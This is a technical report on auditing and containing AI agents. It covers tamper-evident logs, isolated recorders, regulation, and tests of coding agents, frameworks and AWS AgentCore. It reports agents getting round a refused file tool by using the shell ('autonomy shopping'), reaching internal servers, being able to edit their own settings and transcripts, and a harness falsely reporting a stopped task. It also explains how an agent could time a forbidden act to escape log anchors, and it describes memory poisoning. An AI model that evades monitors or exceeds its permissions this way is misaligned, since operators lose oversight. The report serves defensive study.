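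To detect that the end of a log is missing, the shop has to store the latest digest somewhere the agent cannot reach. If an outside service holds the value 74, both of the agent's shortened logs fail the check because neither contains it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides from a separate machine whether to allow agents' actions, provides its latest digest for this purpose. Without an outside copy, a privileged user could rewrite the system's entire log unnoticed.

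### What an agent can hide in 60 seconds

Engineers call a digest lodged outside an anchor. Suppose the shop's recorder sends one every 60 seconds. The agent does something forbidden at a random moment and takes control of the log *d* seconds later. It can remove the entry only if the recorder sent no anchor in between, so

P(hidden) = 1 − *d*/60 when *d* is below 60, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that needs 20 seconds to take over the log has a 67% chance of hiding its action, and one that needs 45 seconds has a 25% chance. But an agent that knows the schedule can act right after an anchor, so the shop can rely only on the guarantee that no entry more than 60 seconds old at the takeover can disappear unnoticed. If each of the shop's 200 daily tasks produces 30 entries, the log grows by 6,000 entries a day, or about four a minute on average, though a busy agent can produce far more in its worst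 minute.

A system with anchors can preserve the log's history from before a break-in, but it cannot guarantee that what an intruder writes afterwards is true. Bindschaedler and colleagues make this distinction following Schneier and Kelsey, who published an early design for secure audit logs in 1999. The intruder could also stop sending anchors, so the outside service should raise an alarm when one is late.

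More frequent anchors shorten the window but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote one anchor per 100 events to a public blockchain and paid $2.30 per 100,000 events, or 0.23 cents per anchor. At that price, one anchor a minute would cost the shop about $1,200 a year. An ordinary storage account with another provider would probably be cheaper. For irreversible actions, the shop can eliminate the window by holding each action until an anchor covers its entry.

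### Forward-secure keys, Merkle trees and outside custodians

Schneier and Kelsey's design protects old entries with a key that keeps changing. The log starts with a secret key, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. After each entry, the recorder replaces the key with its digest, k(i+1) = H(k(i)), and erases the old one. The log is forward-secure because nobody can reverse H to recover an earlier key. An intruder who arrives just before entry 1,000 finds a key for new entries but none for the 999 earlier ones.

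The intruder can still delete the last 50 entries, but cannot write a replacement for entry 950, because the key for that entry is no longer on that machine. The log then ends early, which the shop will notice if it expects a routine entry every minute.

A Merkle tree lets the shop prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. For the four entries above, the recorder would compute a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair, and finally the root, which is a digest of the two pair digests. To prove entry 3, the shop shows the entry, the digest of entry 4 and the joint digest of entries 1 and 2. Anyone who has the root can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. A proof for a log of 1,024 entries needs only ten digests. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites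 use to identify themselves, is built on such a tree.

Hash chains and trees expose tampering but don't prevent it. Write-once storage blocks overwriting and deletion, usually for a set period, so the evidence survives. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage combined with a hash chain sufficient for internal audit. The shop must then make sure that no agent's credential can change the storage rules or close the storage account.

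These measures do not protect a customer who distrusts the shop. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that an append-only log in the operator's own trust domain still requires people to trust the operator. A separate custodian, such as a timestamping service or an auditor who holds the anchors, removes most of the need for that trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues see good reason to use a public blockchain only when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a custodian.

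### An intact log can still be incomplete

Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain over its own record, then made the harness falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, because it detects only changes made after the record is written.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that stronger seals on a log cannot reveal actions the agent omitted from it. For example, an agent's log for a month might show two emails, each with a valid approval. The log would be the same whether those were the only emails or the agent also sent a third without approval and left it out. Nobody who reads only the log can therefore establish that every email had approval. Signatures and anchors do not help, because they cover the same two entries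 in both cases.

The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log lists three emails while the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that is not logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The company at least knows where to look. A single email shown to lack approval refutes the claim that all emails were approved. Confirming that claim is harder, because the company must show that no email could have bypassed the gateway.

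Dai and colleagues tested a second writer that kept its own copy of the traffic outside the harness. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a related test, the best language model detected about half of the alterations when given only the harness's record. The shop's repository, deployment service and payment provider already keep their own logs, so they could serve as second writers. Comparing these logs with the gate's log every night would reveal a release that bypassed the gate.

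Entries can also go missing by accident. In Jing's tests of the four-role system, the log was complete as long as one program wrote at a time. With two programs writing at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were torn. Jing then locked the file so that only one program could write at a time, and made each write wait until the entry was on disk. After that, no records went missing in five repetitions with up to eight programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

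A hash chain would not have revealed the loss if the recorder had computed it only from the surviving entries. Each program should therefore number its entries before sending them, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a lost entry. Software that reads the log also has to count damaged lines, because Jing's software skipped them without reporting it.

The gate can slow down as the log it has to search grows. With 50,000 lines, which the shop would reach in a little over eight days, Jing's system took 164 milliseconds to find a recent approval. Reading the file from the end reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, so an agent that keeps presenting very old approvals could slow everyone down.

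### Airlock: a second machine that records the traffic

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that an agent that has taken over its virtual machine may also have help from the host computer's operating system. Airlock therefore relies on the processor and its firmware to isolate the agent's machine and the supervising machine from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network or disk of its own, so every file request and connection must pass through the supervising machine, which records it.

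The log contains the policies in force, the decision on each file request, each connection the agent requests, and each connection that actually leaves the device. Because file reads and writes are so frequent, the recorder summarizes them in one record per open file. Every two seconds, it chains the new records, computes a Merkle root and sends the root to an append-only ledger run by Microsoft, along with as many of the records as fit into 8 kilobytes. An intruder who later deletes the local log cannot erase what was already sent. When nothing happens, the recorder writes a heartbeat every ten seconds so a reader can distinguish an idle agent from a recorder that has stopped.

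Each new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger confirms its record. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds, and a typical task opened 14.6 such connections, which added about 3.8 seconds. Across 12 test tasks, the average time rose 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, when the researchers switched the ledger on. The same tasks took 85.7 seconds in an ordinary set-up with one virtual machine, so the whole design made them about 11% slower.

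For encrypted connections, the log shows where the agent connected but not what it sent. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups can go ahead before the ledger records them, so someone who takes over the supervising machine could hide the last few seconds of them. The researchers had no commercial processor with the necessary features, so they measured speed on a board that imitates those features. They base their security claims on an analysis of the design and report no attempt to break it. Half of them work for Microsoft, which sells the ledger service.

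### Tracekit Box: a signer at every exit

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) trusts more of the system around the agent. It treats everything in the agent's virtual machine as hostile but trusts the host computer, its operator and the signer, a program that decides on requests and signs the records. The virtual machine has no network card. Connections, credential use, language model calls and finished code changes all leave through exits that the host controls. The signer also decides on every command started in the machine from outside.

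If the system cannot record an action, it stops. It doesn't start without a signer, and if the signer stops responding, it blocks all further commands and connections. If it fails to save a record that a reviewer would need, it shuts down the agent's machine and adds an entry giving the number of missing records. These entries let a reader tell an action that never happened from one that went unrecorded. This design reduces availability, because a broken signer halts all work.

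The system passed all 13 end-to-end checks, including blocking a connection to an unlisted website and refusing a credential in the wrong part of a request. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, 46 of them decisions, in a file that anyone can verify offline. But in all the reported runs, the signer used the same account as the host software that controls the exits. Ghosh explains who could forge a record under different arrangements.

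| Where the signer runs | Who could forge a record |
|---|---|
| Under the same account as the host software | Any program of that user, but not the agent in its virtual machine |
| Under its own account on the same computer | The computer's administrator, or whoever controls the signer's account |
| Under its own account, with a witness on another computer | The same people, but the witness would expose changes to records it has already countersigned |

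The log records only what happens at the exits, not inside the machine. If the agent runs a script with a hundred commands, the log contains one decision and whatever the script did at an exit. Ghosh has not measured how much the system slows an agent down, or told a capable agent to try to escape. The 13 checks show that the exits work as intended in one representative case each, which is weaker evidence than surviving a determined attack would be.

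The choice between the two designs depends on whom the shop distrusts. On the shop's own server, where the agent is the main worry, a signer running under a separate account with anchors stored elsewhere is probably enough. Airlock's extra hardware protection is more useful on a rented computer whose operator the shop does not want to trust.

### What the rules require

NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue that contains the separation-of-duties control, also has a control for logs, AU-9. As Jing notes, it calls for protecting audit information against unauthorised modification and deletion. The organisation decides who is authorised, so if the shop's service account may delete log entries, an agent's deletion under that account is arguably authorised. An enhancement of AU-9 calls for storing audit information on a physically separate system, which comes closer to isolation. The catalogue has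 no general start date for private companies, which follow it by choice or because a contract requires it.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Under a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but one that repairs a shop's checkout page probably would not. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who must write them. Under this wording, a high-risk system could comply with a log that its own agent can edit.

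More detailed standards are being developed. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft on agent identity that requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The draft creates no legal duty, and its minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners more directly addresses agents' access by advising against letting them write to logs, but it is only a recommendation.

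### Privacy, retention and readers

A thorough log of the shop's agents would contain customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps passwords that someone pasted into a bug report. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore encrypt the content of each event and keep it separate from the chain. The chain covers only a digest of that content and basic facts such as the tool and the time. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. This works only if the operator can choose what to hand over, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

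Removing an old entry would break the chain, so *aiAuthZ* keeps the entry and erases only its encrypted content when the retention period ends. It then adds the erasure to the chain as a separate event. The chain still verifies, and the shop can still prove that the gate refused a request on a certain day.

If an entry still contains an ordinary digest of an order number, anyone could work out the number by computing the digests of all 50,000 open orders and seeing which one matches. A digest that also depends on a secret key prevents this.

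How long to keep the content depends on how late problems are discovered. Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident in September 2026, although it happened in January. A company that erased its records after 90 days would have had none left to examine. But keeping everything for years creates a collection worth stealing. For the second writer's record, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and retention.

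The shop's agents should not be able to read the log. It would show them what the recorder misses, and it contains text from strangers that may include planted instructions. A model that helps staff search the log reads the same text, so it should be able to read entries but have no other tools. Security staff can do most of their work with the basic facts. Decrypting the content could require two people, and each decryption should be logged.

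## How coding agents and open frameworks measure up

Airlock and Tracekit Box are research designs. A company that wants an agent today is more likely to install a commercial coding agent or build its own with an open-source framework. Five questions give an informal measure of how far such a product meets the three requirements.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does each agent have its own identity? | Other systems can verify which agent is calling and for whom | The agent has a name inside the product, but other systems cannot verify it | The agent acts as its user |
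| 2. Are credentials kept out of its reach? | A separate component holds every secret | The product hides some secrets, or hides them only after configuration | The agent's commands can read them |
| 3. Is every tool call decided outside the model? | Software or a person decides on every call, whichever tool it uses | Some tools or modes escape the decision | Calls run as the model writes them |
| 4. Does something independent check that the controls are intact? | A component that the agent cannot change compares them with an approved copy | The product itself enforces some settings that an administrator has fixed | Nothing would notice a change |
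| 5. Is the record outside the agent's reach and open to verification? | A separate component writes and keeps a tamper-evident record | A copy leaves the agent's reach, but nobody can verify that it is complete and true | The agent can alter the only record |

The first three questions cover separated access rights, the fourth covers integrity monitoring, and the fifth covers isolated audit. A protection that an administrator has to switch on is rated only "partly", because many installations will run without it.

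### An operating-system checklist for agents

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on coding agents. They took 116 operating system mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in product documentation, source code and research on agents.

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Works as it does in an operating system | 11 |
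| Degraded | Present, but safe only while the model complies or nothing takes an unguarded route | 26 |
| Changed | The function exists but behaves differently, like a log that its subject can rewrite | 14 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |

Seven of the 11 intact mechanisms are ordinary functions. The other four are protections, such as sandboxing, that sit between the agent and the computer it runs on. The researchers found no intact protection inside the agent. For example, all six mechanisms for limiting the use of resources are missing, so an agent can spend its owner's money on tokens without limit. None of the mechanisms for identity and privilege carried over intact.

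Because the list comes from outside the field of agent security, it also reveals gaps that a list of known attacks would miss, such as how an agent knows the time. Ordinary programs cannot set an operating system's clock, but an agent learns the time from text. In the researchers' experiments, a false date in a note had no effect in any of 30 runs because the agents checked the computer's own clock. When a tool returned a false time, however, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. An approval that expires after ten minutes is therefore safe only if the gate or the executor measures the time.

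Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms but based most of their verdicts, 84 in all, on their own analysis of how the products work. Sixteen of the 25 behaved as expected, seven needed a more precise description and two moved from "missing" to "degraded". If two in every 25 untested verdicts were also wrong, about seven would change. Even if all seven were "missing" verdicts, 58 mechanisms, or half the list, would still be rated "missing".

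### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Li and colleagues ran Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 in fresh containers with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In others, a real model chose the actions, and they repeated each of these tests five times. They judged the outcome by inspecting the container afterwards, not by what the agent reported.

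The products have several permission modes. In bypass mode, the agent works without asking for permission; edits mode is intermediate. The results below are those most relevant to the three requirements.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool refused to write outside the project in bypass mode | No | No | Yes |
| Shell command could write there in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
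| Helper could write outside the project exactly when its parent could | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Agent printed a secret belonging to another program when asked | 4 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Agent could edit its own settings file | In bypass mode | In bypass mode | In bypass and edits modes |
| Stopping a background task ended its process | No | Yes | No stop tool |
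| Agent could rewrite its own transcript in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No, because of an unrelated filter |
| Resumed session accepted a forged record as a user message | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs |

Gemini CLI had the strictest file tool, but in all five runs with a real model the agent still wrote the file outside the project, even though nobody was attacking it. In four of those runs, the file tool first refused, and the agent treated the refusal as an obstacle and used another tool. Huang calls this behaviour autonomy shopping.

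Network access showed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address, but in scripted runs a shell command reached an internal server in both products and in Codex CLI. With a real model, the agent reached the server in five of five runs in Codex CLI, one of five in Gemini CLI and none in Claude Code, where it never tried. A shop could not rely on that result, because no control in Claude Code kept the agent from trying.

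Helpers receive their parent's permissions unchanged. This satisfies attenuation, which only requires that authority not grow, but it ignores least privilege. If the maintenance agent used the engineer's account, the shop's test helper would get all 71 of her rights, though it needs only two.

Every harness also allowed one program to read keys and passwords stored in the environment of another program belonging to the same user. Gemini CLI has a zero in the table only because the model masked the secret before printing it, even though the harness had left it readable.

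### Monitors and records within the agent's reach

All three agents could edit their own settings files in at least one mode. Li and colleagues point out that they showed only that the files were writable, and did not test whether the product would adopt the changed settings. Even so, an integrity monitor that relies on such a file may be reading settings the agent wrote.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can have a second model review the agent's actions. When the researchers made this reviewer fail in five different ways, both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. The reviewers approved 30 of 30 harmless actions in Codex CLI and 14 of 15 in Claude Code.

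These reviewers are less independent than they are reliable, because both read the text of the action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's own justification. Anthropic's reviewer performed worse in the company's own test when it was given this kind of material. Codex CLI then stores the verdict in a file that the agent can change. Li and colleagues did not try to persuade a reviewer to approve a harmful action, so their results do not show how often that would work.

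An emergency stop also has to be trustworthy. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. A supervisor who relied on the list would believe the work had ended. A heartbeat or an external check of the running processes would reveal this kind of failure.

When someone resumes an earlier session, each product loads the saved transcript without checking where its contents came from. A correctly formatted forgery therefore reached the model as if the user had written it. In the shop, a forged entry might falsely record that the engineer had approved a release. Resuming did not restore the old permission mode, so the forged message added no permissions, but the agent could still act on it with the new session's rights.

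Notes that an agent keeps for itself have a similar effect. In all three products, text the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the next session, where the harness presents it as instructions. Deleting the file still left a copy of the text in the transcript.

Products did better where a developer had added a specific check. Claude Code and Gemini CLI stop a helper from passing off its report as someone else's message, while in Codex CLI a forged sender line looks the same as a real one. The researchers examined the label but did not measure whether it changed what the parent agent did.

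### How far the experiments reach

The tests used one model, gpt-6.1-sol, so Claude Code and Gemini CLI were not running Anthropic's and Google's models. The scripted results do not depend on the model, but the counts for real-model runs might be different with Claude or Gemini. Five runs is also a small sample. The researchers calculate that an outcome seen in all five might have a true rate as low as 57%.

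All the runs were non-interactive, so nobody could answer permission prompts. Claude Code's default and edits modes depend on these prompts, so the tests leave out its main protection in ordinary use. However, Anthropic's own experiment with testers suggests that people block few dangerous commands. Several of the worst results come from bypass mode, which a user has to choose.

Li and colleagues judge that none of the behaviours they reported to the vendors is an exploit, because each requires write access to the user's files. That is reasonable if the concern is an outsider, but isolated audit is concerned with the agent itself, which might tamper and often already has this access.

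### What administrators can lock

A company can improve on the default settings. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2026, a user can enable it for one project or for all of them, and an organisation can enforce it through managed settings. If the sandbox cannot start because a software component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting that Anthropic described in May 2026 makes Claude Code stop instead.

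The setting matters most to a company with many machines. If the shop had 20 laptops and one lacked the component, the agent on that laptop would run unconfined, contrary to company policy, and only the person who saw the warning would know.

Even when it is running, the sandbox confines only shell commands. It does not cover the built-in tools, the servers that supply extra tools, or the hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in a session. To confine everything together, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container or in its separate sandbox software. This closes the gap the experiments found between tools, but it takes more work to set up.

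The sandbox also restricted writing much more than reading. In October 2025, Anthropic described a default that let commands write only to the working folder but read almost the entire computer. Administrators can restrict this read access, but users can widen it again, according to a University of Vermont staff guide updated on 31 August 2026. Users cannot override an administrator's ban on reading a file with the built-in tools. The shop could therefore stop the file tools from reading a payment key, but a user might still let shell commands read it.

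The guide also states that Claude Code evaluates its permission rules inside its own process, which is the weakest position for a control.

Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Codex*, as of March 2026, the agent runs without network access in a sandbox that the operating system enforces and that usually covers only the current project. A separate policy determines when it must ask for approval. This fits the experiments, in which Codex CLI's default and edits modes relied on the operating system where Claude Code relied on a prompt.

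OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, from June 2026, describes two kinds of company-wide settings for Codex, requirements and managed defaults. Users cannot override requirements, which can cover the approval policy, the reviewer, the sandbox mode, web search and which tool servers users may enable. Users can change managed defaults during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts. An administrator who fixes the approval policy and the sandbox mode should be able to rule out the bypass mode in which most of the failures occurred.

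This arrangement restores the defaults at the next start, but a session may last all day, and the administrator gets no notice that the settings were different in the meantime. The shop would still need its own checker to detect that.

If an administrator allows network access without also enabling Codex's network proxy, the agent's commands can connect to any address. When both are enabled, according to OpenAI, the proxy applies a policy that begins with a list of permitted domains.

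Codex can send events to an outside log system in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format. According to OpenAI, these events include user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, the use of tool servers and the proxy's decisions. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance service. An exported copy improves on the local record because an agent that later edits its transcript cannot change the copy. Exporting does not help if the harness misreports events, as in the tests by Dai and colleagues.

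### Seventy agent projects

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* examines 70 publicly available AI agent projects, from small community tools to industrial systems. The list was finalized on 23 March 2026. Of these projects, 67 are open source. The evidence for the other three came from public material, including a leaked copy of Claude Code's source.

For each project in the survey, AI agents searched the code for relevant passages, and human researchers checked these and decided how to classify the project. People then rechecked a sample of 15 projects. They agreed with 94% of the original entries and then discussed the rest.

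| Feature | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| No isolation from the host computer | 17% |
| No record of security events | 40% |
| Basic text logs | 35% |
| Structured records of who did what and when | 20% |
| Tamper-evident records | 5% |

About 12 projects run the agent's tools directly on the host, and 28 keep no security record. Only three or four keep a tamper-evident one. The survey also found that 70% of the projects can start helper agents in some form, so what helpers inherit is a question for most of them.

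The survey's counts are more dependable than its analysis of which features occur together. It reports that every project with container isolation also had a policy engine, compared with 23% of the others. But it also reports that 89% of projects combine isolation with structured safety controls, which is impossible if 17% have no isolation. The survey doesn't assess whether the mechanisms it records work, and its sample doesn't reflect how many people use each project.

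*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that an automatic scan of six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them as critical, but only 134 fell into its highest confidence level, so the total probably includes many false alarms. *AgentKernel* (2026) observes that most frameworks identify an agent by a self-declared name or a shared key, neither of which proves who built the agent or what it may do.

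### A false note in an agent's memory

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited three agent frameworks: LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK. It checked the documentation, source code and published security studies for six protections. Two people scored each framework on each protection, and a third helped settle disagreements.

| Protection | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
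|---|---|---|---|
| A gate between the model's plan and its execution | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limits on what each session may do | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Checks on what enters long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Checks wherever data passes between components | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Verified messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Optional | Optional | Optional |

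None of the frameworks had any of the six protections switched on by default. Some of the "optional" grades are generous, since the option covers only part of the protection. The OpenAI framework's grade for memory is harsh, because the framework has no memory of its own to protect. The paper appeared in June 2026 but cites documentation from 2024, so some of the grades may be out of date.

The researchers then built an agent on LangChain that decides on applications for a welfare benefit. Applicants qualify if their income is below $40,000 and their household has more than two people. After the agent had processed 10 of 40 applications, a single false policy note entered its memory. Under this policy, the agent should refuse applicants from one region with incomes below $30,000.

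From then on, the agent refused every eligible applicant the note targeted. With a small open model, overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 55.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o followed the note just as consistently, but made fewer other mistakes and still decided 87.5% of all applications correctly. Using a more capable model did not prevent these refusals, because it could not detect that the note was false.

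An office that monitors only overall accuracy can miss this kind of harm. If one customer in ten belongs to a targeted group, refusing everyone in that group lowers overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points. In a further test with five eligibility conditions, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.0%, while wrongful refusals in the targeted region rose from 25% to 87.5%.

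Hossain and colleagues added two small programs. One checks the source and format of each new memory entry, scans it for certain suspicious phrases, and discards entries that fail. The other, a policy gate, allows only listed tools and file locations and limits the number of calls.

| Test | Without the added program | With it | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False note in memory | All targeted decisions corrupted | None corrupted | 0.016 milliseconds |
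| 100 forbidden tool calls | All 100 succeeded | None succeeded | 0.129 milliseconds |

These figures are for the simpler eligibility rule and the small open model. With the five conditions, 16.7% of GPT-4o-mini's targeted decisions still differed from its earlier ones after the memory check was added. The delays from such checks are negligible compared with the seconds a model needs for each step, so speed is no reason to leave them out.

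The perfect scores overstate the protection these programs offer. The memory check looks for fixed phrases, and the researchers admit that a note in different words could get past it. They also offer a proof that a gate and a memory check together prevent one false entry from causing lasting violations, but the proof assumes that the check rejects every harmful entry, which is hard to achieve. The gate's result is more reliable because it depends on lists of tools and locations, not on recognising language. The tests covered only LangChain, and neither program can detect a harmful sequence of permitted steps.

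### What existing tests leave out

Nobody has published comparable grades for a wide range of agent products. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on the security of agents and related engineering, helps to explain why. It proposes a scorecard of eight measures for judging a whole platform and checks which of these measures each of ten existing benchmarks covers.

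| Measure | Benchmarks that cover it at least partly |
|---|---|
| How often the agent exceeds its declared permissions | 0 of 10 |
| Time to recover after a compromise | 0 of 10 |
| Whether actions and memories have a verifiable source | 0 of 10 |
| Whether a changed plan needs new authorisation | 0 of 10 |
| Whether a corrupted memory survives into later sessions | 1 of 10 |
| How complete the audit record is | 0 of 10 |
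| Time to withdraw a permission | 0 of 10 |
| How useful the agent remains under safeguards | 3 of 10 |

The benchmarks mostly measure how often an attack succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. A product could do well on both even if all its agents share one account or can edit their own logs. Chen and colleagues note that some of the gaps have a practical cause. For instance, a benchmark can't measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions if the product has no standard way to declare them.

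Research on defences is just as uneven. Of the 12 defence systems the paper compares, 11 control tool use, but only two address containment while the agent is running and only four address auditability, even counting partial coverage. None protects the integrity of memory, which all three frameworks in the audit by Hossain and colleagues also failed to protect. One researcher classified all 50 papers, 37 of which were preprints. The search ended in March 2026, so newer work may have narrowed these gaps.

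### The products against the five questions

None of the six products gets a "yes" on any question. The coding agents score lowest on identity and credentials, where they depend on the user's account, and higher where an administrator can lock settings in advance. Codex CLI gets a "partly" for its record only if the company exports the events.

Some of the other grades might improve with more evidence. Gemini CLI's grades are based only on the experiments, which tested what the product did, not what an administrator could lock. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the grade for the record applies to the local transcript. Sending a copy elsewhere would raise it to "partly".

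The framework audit did not cover credentials, integrity checks or protected records, so those cells have no grade. The criterion closest to identity was whether agents can verify one another's messages. AutoGPT has no policy layer and gets a "partly" on the third question only because users can have a person supervise it.

| Product | 1. Own identity | 2. Credentials out of reach | 3. Calls decided outside the model | 4. Independent check of controls | 5. Protected, verifiable record |
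|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 | Partly: University of Vermont, August 2026 | Partly: Anthropic, May 2026 | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 |
| Codex CLI | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 | Partly: OpenAI, March 2026 | Partly: OpenAI, June 2026 | Partly: OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 | Partly: Li and colleagues, 2026 | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 | No: Li and colleagues, 2026 |
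| LangChain | No: Hossain and colleagues, June 2026 | Not assessed | Partly: Hossain and colleagues, June 2026 | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| AutoGPT | No: Hossain and colleagues, June 2026 | Not assessed | Partly: Hossain and colleagues, June 2026 | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Partly: Hossain and colleagues, June 2026 | Not assessed | Partly: Hossain and colleagues, June 2026 | Not assessed | Not assessed |

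## How managed enterprise platforms measure up

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI scored badly mainly because they run under their user's account, which also holds their settings and transcripts. A hosted platform runs the agent on the provider's servers, so the provider can keep credentials, rules and logs where the agent cannot reach them. The customer gets this separation without building it but has to trust the provider to maintain it.

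OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security chiefs, divides responsibility between the provider and the customer. The provider is responsible for securing the service, isolating customers from one another and protecting any credentials it stores. The customer decides who may start an agent, which data and applications the agent may use, and which actions need approval. A platform can therefore offer a good control that a customer never switches on.

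Most public evidence on these platforms comes from the providers' own documentation, which describes what a component should do. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on coding agents, where researchers inspected the results.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two products for running agents. Bedrock Agents is part of its service for using language models. AgentCore is a set of separate components that also works with agents a company hosts itself. Suppose the online shop moves its maintenance and customer-service agents to AgentCore.

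When the shop deploys an agent on AgentCore's own servers, AWS automatically creates an identity for it. If the agent runs on the shop's servers, someone has to create the identity by hand. According to AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* (June 2026 version), each agent has a unique identity, and an encrypted vault stores the passwords, keys and tokens that agents need. AWS states in its glossary that the vault releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that first obtained it. The customer-service agent therefore could not use one customer's token while working for another.

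The vault does not keep every secret away from the agent. AWS's development kit fetches a credential and hands it to the agent's code when needed, and AWS also lets customers forward a user's full access token to that code. This saves customers from writing keys into settings files, but anyone who takes over the code can use the token. With a broker, the credential would never enter the agent's environment. AgentCore also supports what AWS calls impersonation, where the agent presents credentials it was given and the receiving service uses them to decide whether to allow the request. That service may then identify the request as the user's and not the agent's.

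AgentCore's policy gate became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Tool calls pass through a component called the Gateway, which checks each one against a policy engine's rules before the tool runs. Rules can depend on the user's identity and the details of the call (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, undated). For example, the shop could refuse any cancellation whose customer number doesn't match the person in the conversation. Staff can write rules in plain English, which AWS translates into its policy language, Cedar. Software then checks for rules that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy.

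A second policy language, Dogwood, supports rules that depend on what has already happened in a session. These rules can require an approval before a transfer, block an action after a set number of uses, or keep a running total under a budget. If the shop only limits each refund to €50, an agent can still make any number of them. A budget of €500 per session stops it after ten €50 refunds. But these rules cover one session at a time, so an agent that could open 20 sessions could still refund €10,000. Muruaga's gate against forbidden combinations has the same limitation.

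The policy engine checks only the calls that go through the Gateway. If the agent's code can contact the order system directly, those calls bypass the rules, and the Gateway fails Anderson's test that a reference monitor must always be invoked. The shop has to block any route around the Gateway itself.

### One setting that turns refusals into notes

An attached engine refuses any call that no rule permits, and a single prohibition overrides every permission. In LOG_ONLY mode, the engine evaluates each call and records a decision, but the Gateway does not act on it. The August 2026 version of AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends this mode for trying out new rules on real traffic. The guide describes enforcement as the default, but AWS's technical reference marks the setting as required, so a developer who attaches an engine as the reference describes has to choose a mode.

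Anyone with permission to update the Gateway can switch a working engine to LOG_ONLY, and anyone with permission to update a policy can do the same to a single rule. Changes to a rule take effect within a few seconds, so a periodic checker could miss a brief switch to LOG_ONLY and back. No agent should therefore hold these permissions, though a maintenance agent for the shop's AWS account might well have them.

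In LOG_ONLY mode, the log includes refusals that did not block anything, so an investigator who finds a refused release has to know which mode applied at the time. The shop should store the mode with each decision and compare the logged refusals with the releases that took place.

Customers are largely responsible for checking that the gate is present and active. Trend Micro, a security company, publishes a procedure for checking whether a Gateway has a policy engine. An engine in LOG_ONLY mode would pass that check, so the customer also has to check the mode and the rules. Prowler's *CloudTrail logs Amazon Bedrock API calls for security auditing* describes an automatic check that at least one active log covers Bedrock. Both checks can run under an account that no agent can use, but they establish only that a control exists.

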